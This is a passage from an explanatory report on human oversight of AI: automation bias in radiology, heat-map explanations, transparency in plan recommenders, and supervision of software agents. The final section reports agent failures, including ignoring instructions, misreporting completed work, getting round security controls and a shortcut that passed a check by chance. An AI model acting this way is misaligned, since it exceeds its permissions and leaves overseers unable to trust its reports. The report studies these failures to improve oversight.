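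Breast screening has the same problem. In a study by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists made the final decision on mammograms (breast X-rays) that either an AI system or another radiologist had read first. The researchers estimate that, at a cancer rate of 0.6%, radiologists would recall 208 of every 1,000 women for further tests when AI read first, and only 2.7% of those recalls would find cancer. When another radiologist read first, they would recall 168 women per 1,000, and 3.0% of those recalls would find cancer.

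People also miss more targets as targets become rarer, according to Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally screened these women found 61% and wrongly recalled 2%. The original readers also had information about patients' symptoms and biopsies, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. Most experiments on AI advice also use image sets in which targets are unusually common, so their readers may be more alert than people doing the job every day.

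### Unreadable images and unfamiliar places

Suppose cloud covers a fifth of the 100,000 tiles and the targets are evenly spread. The system can then find only 95% of the 80 visible targets, or 76. An analyst who relied on the advertised 95% would expect 5 misses when there were 24. A map that shades the cloudy tiles would show her where another satellite pass or a radar image is worth requesting.

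For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand who used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The system had matched specialists in controlled tests, but it did not grade photographs below a certain quality, and poor lighting in the clinics produced many of these. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and patients could need another appointment or a long journey.

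An AI system's refusal to grade a blurred photograph is sensible, because a guess could miss disease, but it is much more useful if it comes with a reason. A nurse who sees only that the image is ungradable doesn't know whether to darken the room, clean the lens or send the patient to a specialist.

The National Academies committee says the system "proved unusable" in the clinics. That seems too strong, given a later Thai trial of 7,651 patients. In that trial, reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution.

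The quality of an image depends heavily on who takes it. MDedge reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, which used a trained photographer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people each took ultrasound images of the same five patients. The AI system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who took the images. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that an accuracy figure based on carefully chosen images may not apply to the images an analyst works with.

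Error rates also change when a system is used in a new place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's X-rays fairly well by likelihood of fluid, but nearly all the scores fell below the threshold the researchers had set at NIH. Detection of some other findings improved. The National Academies committee expects similar problems when a military system trained to find targets in one region is used in another. An analyst in the new region needs miss and false alarm rates measured there, which requires labeling local images.

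### How people respond to wrong marks

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

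| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are very large, but every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how often the radiologists would have rated the same 12 correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real one would be.

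Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

When an AI system marks up images, missing marks can be more dangerous than false ones. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 British screening readers as they read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system. On cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they fixed their eyes on fewer points per second. On healthy mammograms where the system raised false alarms,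 they did better with AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

This may be because the marks carried scores. The system marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100, so a reader with doubts about a marked shadow could see that its score was low. An unmarked cancer had no score that might prompt a second look. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should set thresholds to avoid misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. But readers also take longer on cases with more marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

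Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second session, in which the radiologists could see AI scores and marks. With AI, they wrongly recalled 14% of healthy women instead of 33%, but found 75% of cancers instead of 81%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed. In the individual readings, they changed a recall to a non-recall 168 times and did the reverse only 6 times. They mostly used the system as a reason to dismiss their own suspicions. In ordinary screening, where readers already cleared 98% of healthy women, there would be far fewer false recalls to prevent.

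AI marks still help people on many images. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI support were more accurate, spent longer on the marked areas and looked less at the rest of the breast. This uses their time well when the AI has marked every cancer, but it makes them less likely to find one that the AI missed.

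A warning about likely confusions should therefore focus on the errors people miss. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the second readers corrected 63% of the system's false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Radiologists have more to gain from a warning about masses, even though false alarms on large deposits may be more obvious mistakes.

### Boxes and heat maps

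The simplest mark is a box around the suspected object, with a label and a score. The analyst can check the detection by looking inside the box. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels that most influenced the network's output. It is meant to help her notice when the network has relied on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to compare types of explanation. Participants rated a box with a written report the most understandable, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for a box alone, 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for a heat map. They also made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but each type of explanation came with only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis, so the images themselves could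 account for the difference.

To see what a heat map can reveal, it helps to know how some networks compute their scores. The last layers produce a coarse grid over the image, where *A*_k(*x*) is how strongly feature *k* appears at position *x*. The network averages each feature over the *n* positions, multiplies the average by a learned weight *w*_k and adds up the results. A class activation map uses the same numbers before averaging:

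*M*(*x*) = Σ_k *w*_k *A*_k(*x*)

Apart from a constant, the score for the label is then the average of the map:

score = (1/*n*) Σ_x *M*(*x*)

As Chapagai and colleagues point out, the map only rearranges the score, so it is not independent evidence that the label is right. If a network labels a haystack as a truck, the map will probably highlight the haystack. The map can show an analyst that the network relied on the wrong part of the picture, but not that it misidentified the object in the right part.

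Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps could warn of errors, using 303,768 decisions per network. For each map, they measured how strongly the colouring was concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct positive finding would outrank a wrong one on this measure, where chance is 50%, and did the same for the network's confidence. For one of the networks, the results were:

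| Where the X-rays came from | Heat map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Adding the heat map to a confidence-based warning helped by at most about one percentage point, and in Hanoi it made this network's warnings worse. No one looked at the maps in this test, and a radiologist might notice more than whether the colours fall on the chest.

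Studies with people have also been discouraging. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies and found that heat maps often made no difference or did harm. When people had to judge the image itself, heat maps usually helped only if the AI was right, so they were least useful when an analyst had to catch a mistake. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. When the heat maps led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

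A misleading heat map can lead people to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the system correctly classified as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The researchers chose this case as an example of disagreement, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

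The best result for heat maps comes from an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed the altered ratings 36.1% of the time without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

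This may overstate the benefit. The heat maps always came last, after the radiologists had seen the images twice and used the AI for a whole session. The researchers also altered the rating after the network had produced it. If the heat maps still reflected the original output, they could contradict the altered rating, whereas a network that makes a real mistake produces a heat map that matches its rating. In an earlier mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), radiologists often consulted the heat maps but were still wrong 72% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

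### Similar cases and written reports

A system can also retrieve past images that resemble the current one, along with what they turned out to show. If 8 of the 20 most similar images it labelled as trucks were actually of haystacks, the analyst learns how often the system errs on such images and which mistake to check for. The retrieved images need confirmed labels, because the system's own earlier labels could repeat its mistakes. The system should also show similar images that it labelled differently.

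There is less evidence on showing people how a classifier handled past images than on showing them heat maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people saw how a classifier had handled similar images, then predicted what it would do with a new one. Adding heat maps to the examples improved their predictions significantly, but they were still right only 60.7% of the time. The maps were almost no help in explaining why the classifier had missed something.

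Models that handle both images and text can write a report on an image or answer questions about it. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that radiologists read bedside chest X-rays faster and more accurately when AI had filled in a draft report. Novices gained the most and became as accurate as their more experienced colleagues. But current models are still weak at visual perception, and a fluent report can contain mistakes, so an analyst should check each statement in a draft against the image. This is easier if the statement links to a box on the image.

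### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane's experiment suggests that having analysts record their own judgement before seeing the AI's does little by itself to reduce anchoring. Without heat maps, radiologists followed the AI's wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own reading, they changed a correct reading to match it in 61 of 180. The figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the 65 errors might have occurred without any AI.

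Recording the initial judgement also lets a hospital count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and the reverse. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A clinician can judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's result, but nobody can read 100,000 tiles before looking at the alerts. An organisation could instead mix the 1,094 alerts with some tiles the AI did not mark, and hide the AI's marks until the analyst has answered.

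Telling people where a mark came from may also help. Sossavi and colleagues randomly assigned second readers to be told or not told whether the first reader was an AI system or a radiologist. Readers who were told corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors, compared with 13.6% for those who weren't. Informed readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. But this scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 marks on real cancers.

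### Identifying ships

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, studied a task closer to military surveillance. Twenty-seven civilian staff at an Australian defence research organisation classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect. A scripted agent recommended an answer based on a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensors. It was right for 14 of the 20 vessels in each session. The participant could see information from their own ship that the agent lacked, which caused the agent's errors.

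Each participant used three displays. The most basic showed in colour whether a vessel's appearance, movement and electronic signals suggested a threat. The next added written reasons, and the most detailed added both reasons and projections.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time to reject wrong advice correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 83% | 26 seconds |
| With reasons | 94% | 76% | 33 seconds |
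| With reasons and projections | 98% | 81% | 33 seconds |

The fuller displays made people significantly better at accepting right advice but not at rejecting wrong advice, much as in the 2024 study's choice between two vehicles. With only six errors per session, Chan could have missed a moderate effect. The explanations may also have failed to help because they covered only the information the agent had, while its errors came from information it lacked. A note that the agent had not used the ship's radar would have shown people where to look.

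### Sorting alerts and searching for misses

An analyst who can't examine every alert can start with those that have the highest confidence. When Chapagai and colleagues kept the higher-confidence half of one network's positive findings in Hanoi, the share that were false fell from 57% to 42%. But the other half still contained about a third of the real findings, so the analyst shouldn't discard it.

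Confidence can also help find misses, many of which fall just below the alert threshold. When Chapagai and colleagues compared missed findings with correct negatives, the network was less confident about the missed finding in roughly 70–84% of pairs. An analyst with spare time should therefore check the unmarked tiles with the highest target scores.

This won't reveal a target the system confidently classified as empty ground. Random checks can reveal some of these misses. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an English evaluation in which people reviewed a random 10% of the cases the software had cleared. But in the satellite example, a 10% check would mean examining about 9,900 unmarked tiles for a 41% chance of including at least one of the five misses.

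Planting images with known targets among the unmarked tiles is more efficient. If the system and the analyst together miss 12 of 100 planted targets, the organisation can estimate how many real ones they are missing. Planting would also make targets less rare, which might keep the analyst more alert. But the planted targets have to resemble real ones, including new types of vehicle and camouflaged targets, or the estimate will be too low.

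## Course-of-action recommendation

A course-of-action recommender proposes a plan, sometimes with an alternative, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. An army staff might use one to plan a river crossing, or an emergency office to decide which villages to evacuate first.

Whether a plan is good depends on what people want and on events that haven't happened yet, whereas a label on a satellite image is either right or wrong. When a dispatcher rejects a plan her program recommends, nobody finds out how it would have turned out. She therefore learns only slowly when to trust the program's plans, and depends more on what she can find out before deciding.

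### What the decision-maker needs to know

Many planning programs give each plan a score by adding up its costs, weighted by importance:

*S* = Σ *w*_k *x*_k

Here *x*_k is the plan's cost on criterion *k*, such as time or money, and *w*_k is the weight of that criterion. The program recommends the plan with the lowest score. Suppose the dispatcher has to get blood to two hospitals, and her program compares sending one van to both with sending a van to each:

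| | Minutes to last delivery | Cost in pounds | Score with 60% weight on time | Score with 80% weight on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: one van | 50 | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Plan B: two vans | 35 | 70 | 49 | 42 |

The program gives time a weight of 60% and recommends Plan A. Plan B is better if that weight is above two-thirds, so a dispatcher who knows that one hospital is nearly out of blood may rightly prefer it, even though the program's arithmetic is correct. To understand why she disagrees with the program, she needs to know its goals and weights.

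The program may also have discarded some plans before scoring any. For example, a drone might be able to deliver the blood in 20 minutes, but a rule in the program forbids flights in strong wind. If the wind has dropped since the last forecast, the drone may be the best option even though it never appeared on the screen. The dispatcher therefore needs to know which constraints the program applied and which options they ruled out.

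Plan A also rests on the assumption that the river road is clear. An extra five minutes on that road would add three points to Plan A's score, making it equal to Plan B's. Finally, she needs the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. A plan that takes 50 minutes on average might still have a one-in-five chance of taking more than an hour, which matters a great deal if the second hospital will run out of blood in an hour.

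### Choosing between plans for uncrewed vehicles

Most experiments on course-of-action recommendations use a simple version of the task. The participant receives a mission, such as searching an area for a boat, and an agent ranks two plans that use different drones, ground vehicles or vessels. The experimenter decides in advance which plan is right, and can then count how often participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The agents are simulated and do not learn.

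*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known result, which is also one of the most favourable. Every participant used three displays, with eight missions on each. In three of the eight, the agent's top plan was wrong because it did not account for outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. According to Bhaskara, participants received four messages, two of them relevant, before learning their objective, so they could know things that the agent had missed.

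The first display gave only the basic plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour. The third showed the agent's uncertainty with faded wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

| Information added | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
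|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Up 11 points, to 87% | Up 12 points |
| Uncertainty | Up 2 points, to 89% | Up 14 points |

The fuller displays did not increase participants' response time or workload. The two-point rise was not reliable, so the benefit of showing uncertainty came almost entirely from participants catching bad plans. Confidence labels had no such benefit in the 2024 study of vehicle choices. This may be because an operator who reads a note about fog knows what to check, whereas one who reads "somewhat confident" knows only that something may be wrong.

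Each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so 14 points is less than half a plan per person. The agent was also wrong in three of eight missions, a higher error rate than most organisations would tolerate, which gave people more reason to be suspicious.

Stowers and colleagues used a similar task, defending a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles, in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). In an early version that Bhaskara reviewed, all three displays gave reasons. The second also gave predicted outcomes, and the third added uncertainty. The third display also stated the assumption the agent made to handle that uncertainty: "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". This is useful to an operator who knows that the man is hiding in a forest and may be hard to find.

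People accepted correct plans most often with the third display and least often with the first, but the early paper reported no statistical test of this difference. They also rated the display that showed uncertainty as less usable. The National Academies committee cites a 2017 paper by the same team in which adding uncertainty improved performance.

The effect of transparency on trust is inconsistent across studies. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, trust in Mercado's experiment rose only when the display also showed uncertainty. Showing an agent's uncertainty could plausibly raise or lower trust, since it makes the agent look both more candid and less certain.

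### RoboLeader

In the experiments so far, more information generally helped, but *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a case in which it did harm. Participants guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated environment while answering messages from command and looking out for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. This was the task with the hour-old fog report. The study examined when people would become complacent and accept bad suggestions.

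In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. They were less complacent when the agent, RoboLeader, gave reasons for its recommendations. Adding the age of the report made them more complacent again, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less closely. Participants seem to have resolved the ambiguity by agreeing with the agent.

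In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Access to the agent's reasons had little effect, and individual differences may have mattered more. This makes sense, because someone who knows about fog on one route and a possible ambush on the other can compare the routes herself. The result also suggests that fuller information about the options can limit the harm from an ambiguous explanation. That inference rests on a comparison between two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

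Showing people the reasons may also have helped only modestly overall. Bhaskara reports that in one RoboLeader study, people who saw the reasons scored only marginally higher on correct acceptances and correct rejections combined than people who did not.

### When explanations help only with good plans

A group at the University of Western Australia has repeatedly found that transparency helps people accept correct plans but does not help them reject wrong ones. Its experiments use the same basic task as the 2024 confidence study.

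Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested 193 people on 120 missions each, with advice from an automated aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Half the participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The other half also saw how it calculated them, including which hazards it counted and how much it added or subtracted for each.

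The calculations raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. They had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong plans. But a hit in this experiment required people both to accept the right plan and to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so some of the rise may reflect better checking rather than just more agreement.

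The calculations were especially useful with the less reliable aid. Without them, people had a lower hit rate with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid, but the hit rates did not differ significantly when the calculations were shown. A system with a poor record can still produce many good plans, and these people could recognise them from the calculations.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments by the same group. More transparent displays led to more hits, better sensitivity, faster correct decisions and lower workload. They did not increase correct rejections, and they made people more inclined to agree with the aid. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft) found that transparency did not remove the harmful effects of time pressure.

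In a study by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), participants rejected fewer wrong plans when the display was more transparent and were worse at telling right plans from wrong ones, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. An explanation can therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong plan.

### Why people don't catch more bad plans

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft tested whether a recommendation makes people stop examining the information beside it. The analysis covered 142 people, who each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, with the same information available both times. A third saw no extra information, a third saw the system's scores, and a third saw both its scores and its calculations. The system recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions.

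People who saw the extra information judged correctly whether it was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant, but it is too small to suggest that people had stopped reading. They also chose better when they had the recommendation:

| | Correct choices with extra information |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 86% |
| Recommendation | 91% |

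The researchers expected extra information to be more useful without a recommendation. It appeared to be more useful with one, although the interaction was not significant (p = 0.28). Hiding the recommendation to make people think harder would have been a mistake in this task.

A second explanation is that people scrutinise a system less when it seldom fails. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people who saw the calculations rejected 76% of wrong plans from the 65%-reliable aid but only 65% of those from the 90%-reliable aid. This could also explain Mercado's result, since that agent was right in only five of eight missions. But the evidence is not strong, because the 2023 experiment found no significant interaction between transparency and reliability (p = 0.12). In Chan's ship-identification study, explanations also did not help people reject wrong advice, even though the agent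 was wrong on 30% of vessels.

Checking a reliable system less can be sensible, unless a rare bad plan would have serious consequences. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of higher stakes. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in that study verified more advice and rejected more wrong plans when a mistake cost them more of their bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues did not find the same effect on rejections in their own experiment, so operators can't be relied on to adjust their checking to the stakes.

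It may also be easier to confirm a good plan than to find the flaw in a bad one. With the Australian aid, people had to notice that a hazard's symbol was missing from the chart, whereas Mercado's third display stated what information the agent lacked. If this difference matters, the dispatcher's screen should display "does not include this morning's flood warnings" instead of leaving her to notice that they're missing.

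Finally, people may become better at recognising wrong plans but also more willing to accept all plans, so that the two effects cancel out. In the 2024 study, people who had the transparent display but no confidence labels accepted 91% of right plans and rejected 73% of wrong ones. If the display had left them just as able to tell right plans from wrong ones but no more willing to agree, the figures would have been about 89% and 77%. The shift towards agreement therefore led them to accept about four more wrong plans in every 100.

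The increase in agreement and the effect of reliability have the most direct support, but none of the experiments separates all these explanations. A better test would vary how often the agent fails and whether its display indicates what it has left out, with everything else kept the same.

### What the reviews agree on

Four reviews have found transparency beneficial overall, with different emphases:

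| Review | Evidence | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara (2017) | 5 studies | Reasons generally help, but further information sometimes does harm |
| van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) | 17 studies | Promising for awareness and performance when people respond to proposals or supervise, without added workload |
| Wickens and colleagues (2022) | 15 studies | Transparency counters some of the harm from being out of the loop |
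| Sargent and colleagues (2023) | A meta-analysis | A large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, but more dependence on automation |

The National Academies committee describes the Wickens review, and Pharmer and colleagues describe the Sargent review. The four reviews draw on overlapping research, so they are not independent confirmations. For example, Mercado's experiment was one of the five in Bhaskara's review.

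Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 studies, only six of which asked people to respond to an agent's proposals. They identify only one of those six, a study of airline pilots, as using experts. A student who has just learned the rules of a vehicle task has little except the display to compare a plan with. An experienced planner might spot a bad plan from its outline, or dismiss a good one because it is unfamiliar.

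Sargent's finding that people depended more on transparent automation also matters, because average accuracy can rise even as people accept more bad plans. If a system is right 80% of the time, a display that leads people to accept five percentage points more of its right plans and reject five points fewer of its wrong ones raises overall accuracy by three points.

### Showing several plans

Designers could show several plans side by side, with the predicted time, cost and risks of each, instead of presenting one for approval. A dispatcher could then see that one plan costs £30 more than another but saves 15 minutes, and decide whether that is worth it. This suits decisions in which people disagree about how much time, cost and risk matter, since the dispatcher doesn't have to accept the program's weighting.

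Offering several plans is useful only if they differ in ways that matter. If the program's best three plans all use the river road, a single flood will ruin all three. The program should include at least one plan that would still work if the program's most doubtful assumption were false. It can also label each plan with the conditions that favour it, such as "best if the river road stays open".

However, comparing options takes effort. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2015) in which people directed a team of soldiers and chose among three routes at a time, trying to use as few resources as possible. The display coloured each route by how much energy or time it required. Other versions added reasons, and then a graph of how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission, but people performed worse with the additional information. Showing a few differences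 between options in plain figures may be more useful than giving a complete account of each one.

### Explanations on request

Another option is to let the operator decide when to see more. Tatasciore and colleagues expected that people who asked for an explanation would read it more carefully. In two experiments, 73 and 88 students could choose the basic or the transparent display for each mission.

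Participants chose the transparent display on only 39% and 43% of missions in the two experiments, although it added no waiting time. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never chose it. Participants in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they rated as harder, but not significantly more often when a mistake would have more serious consequences. Neither experiment showed that having the choice made people more accurate than having a fixed display.

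In an earlier vehicle experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, with similar accuracy. Letting people request information can therefore save time, but it can't replace a warning.

### Critiques and what-if questions

A system can also wait for the person to make a plan and then criticise it. The dispatcher would choose two vans herself, and the program would criticise her choice only if it rated another plan higher or found that hers broke a constraint. She would have to think about the problem before seeing the program's answer, and its criticisms would be about a plan she already understood.

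The figures from *Deciphering Automation Transparency* give a rough idea of how this might work. In training, people chose correctly 86% of the time without help, and the system was right 82.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, then in 100 missions:

| Person | System | Missions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 71 | No objection |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | A useful objection |
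| Right | Wrong | 15 | A mistaken objection |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | No objection to a bad plan |

The critic would raise 27 objections and could reveal 12 of the person's 14 mistakes, but more than half its objections would be wrong. People who always deferred to it would do worse than they would alone. A useful critic therefore has to give a reason the person can check, such as "this van's refrigerator is out of service". These figures come from a choice between two options, whereas in a real plan with dozens of steps, the critic could be right about one step and wrong about another.

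Making a plan first also takes time, and people may become attached to their plan. A critic that only looks for faults won't suggest a better plan that the person never considered. Miller (2023), cited in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, argues for a related approach, hypothesis-driven decision support, in which a system offers evidence for and against the options a person is considering.

What-if questions let a person test a plan before accepting it. The dispatcher might ask what would happen if the river road took ten minutes longer. Plan A's score would rise from 46 to 52, and the program would switch to Plan B, which scores 49. She would learn that the recommendation is sensitive to the travel time on that road, so a call to check the road is worthwhile. Raising the weight on time to 80% would cause the same switch, showing her that the choice depends on a value judgement as well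 as a fact.

The user may not know which what-if questions to ask, so the program should show the smallest changes that would reverse its advice, such as five more minutes on the river road or a weight on time above 67%. These answers still come from the program's model of the world. If that model lists both hospitals as accepting deliveries at night, and one doesn't, every what-if answer will contain the same mistake.

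### Language-model planners

A language model can propose five plans, criticise the dispatcher's own plan and answer her what-if questions, all in ordinary language. The agents in the vehicle experiments used defined criteria, and the displays could show how those criteria led to a recommendation. But a language model that writes a plan directly may never have calculated a score. Even if it writes that it chose two vans because speed matters most, speed may have had little influence on the plan.

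A designer can test whether a model's stated reason determined its plan by changing the goals and running the model several more times. If the stated reason for using two vans was to save time, but the model still proposes two vans when time is unimportant and money is short, that reason probably did not determine the plan. Five plans from one model may also be much the same plan in different words, so the display should compare their routes, resources and assumptions as well as their wording.

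In a safer design, the language model turns the dispatcher's request into goals, weights and constraints, and a conventional planning program calculates the options. The dispatcher can then check whether "get it there quickly, but don't waste vans" became a weight of 60% or 80% on time. The language model can still misinterpret the request, but the mistake is in a short list that the dispatcher can correct before any van leaves.

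The vehicle experiments also suggest how to test such planners with military or emergency staff. Researchers should include some plans with realistic flaws, such as a bridge too weak for the vehicles, and record separately how often staff accept sound plans and how often they reject flawed ones. They should also check whether staff who change a flawed plan fix the flaw. A planner that persuades people to accept its mistakes could score well in a trial that measured only how fast staff produced a plan or how much they liked the tool.

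## Supervising software agents

A course-of-action recommender only proposes a plan, but a software agent also carries it out. Most current agents combine a language model with software that lets the model act. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web. The software performs the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then chooses the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times over several hours, and the agent may hand parts of the job to other agents.

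Suppose the dispatcher asks an agent to draw up next month's delivery schedule from three years of records. It cleans the records, writes a program to estimate journey times, has a second agent look up when each hospital accepts deliveries, and returns a schedule six hours later. If the agent took 300 steps, checking each one for 20 seconds would take her 100 minutes.

Logs can be long even for trivial tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words.

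### What supervisors miss

The dispatcher's schedule might look fine and still hide problems like these:

- The agent dropped 400 journeys that had no recorded arrival time. Many were vans that had turned back in floods, so its estimates for the river road are too optimistic. It never mentioned this choice.
- She told it to keep the refrigerated vans for blood, but it used one for bandages.
- It reported that all 12 hospitals had confirmed their delivery times, but the second agent checked only nine.

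In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for such failures. Using a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a job in a way the user hadn't expected. In 15.4% of these, the largest category, the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the agreed or expected course, in 10.3% it misreported what it had done, and in 7.5% it did work outside the task.

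These percentages don't show how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the share who had met each kind of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across 23 kinds of failure). These included getting round a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting completed work. Participants were rating written scenarios, so their answers only show what they expect to notice. Neither the Reddit posts nor the survey can count failures that nobody noticed.

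Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin of error. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

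### How developers supervise agents

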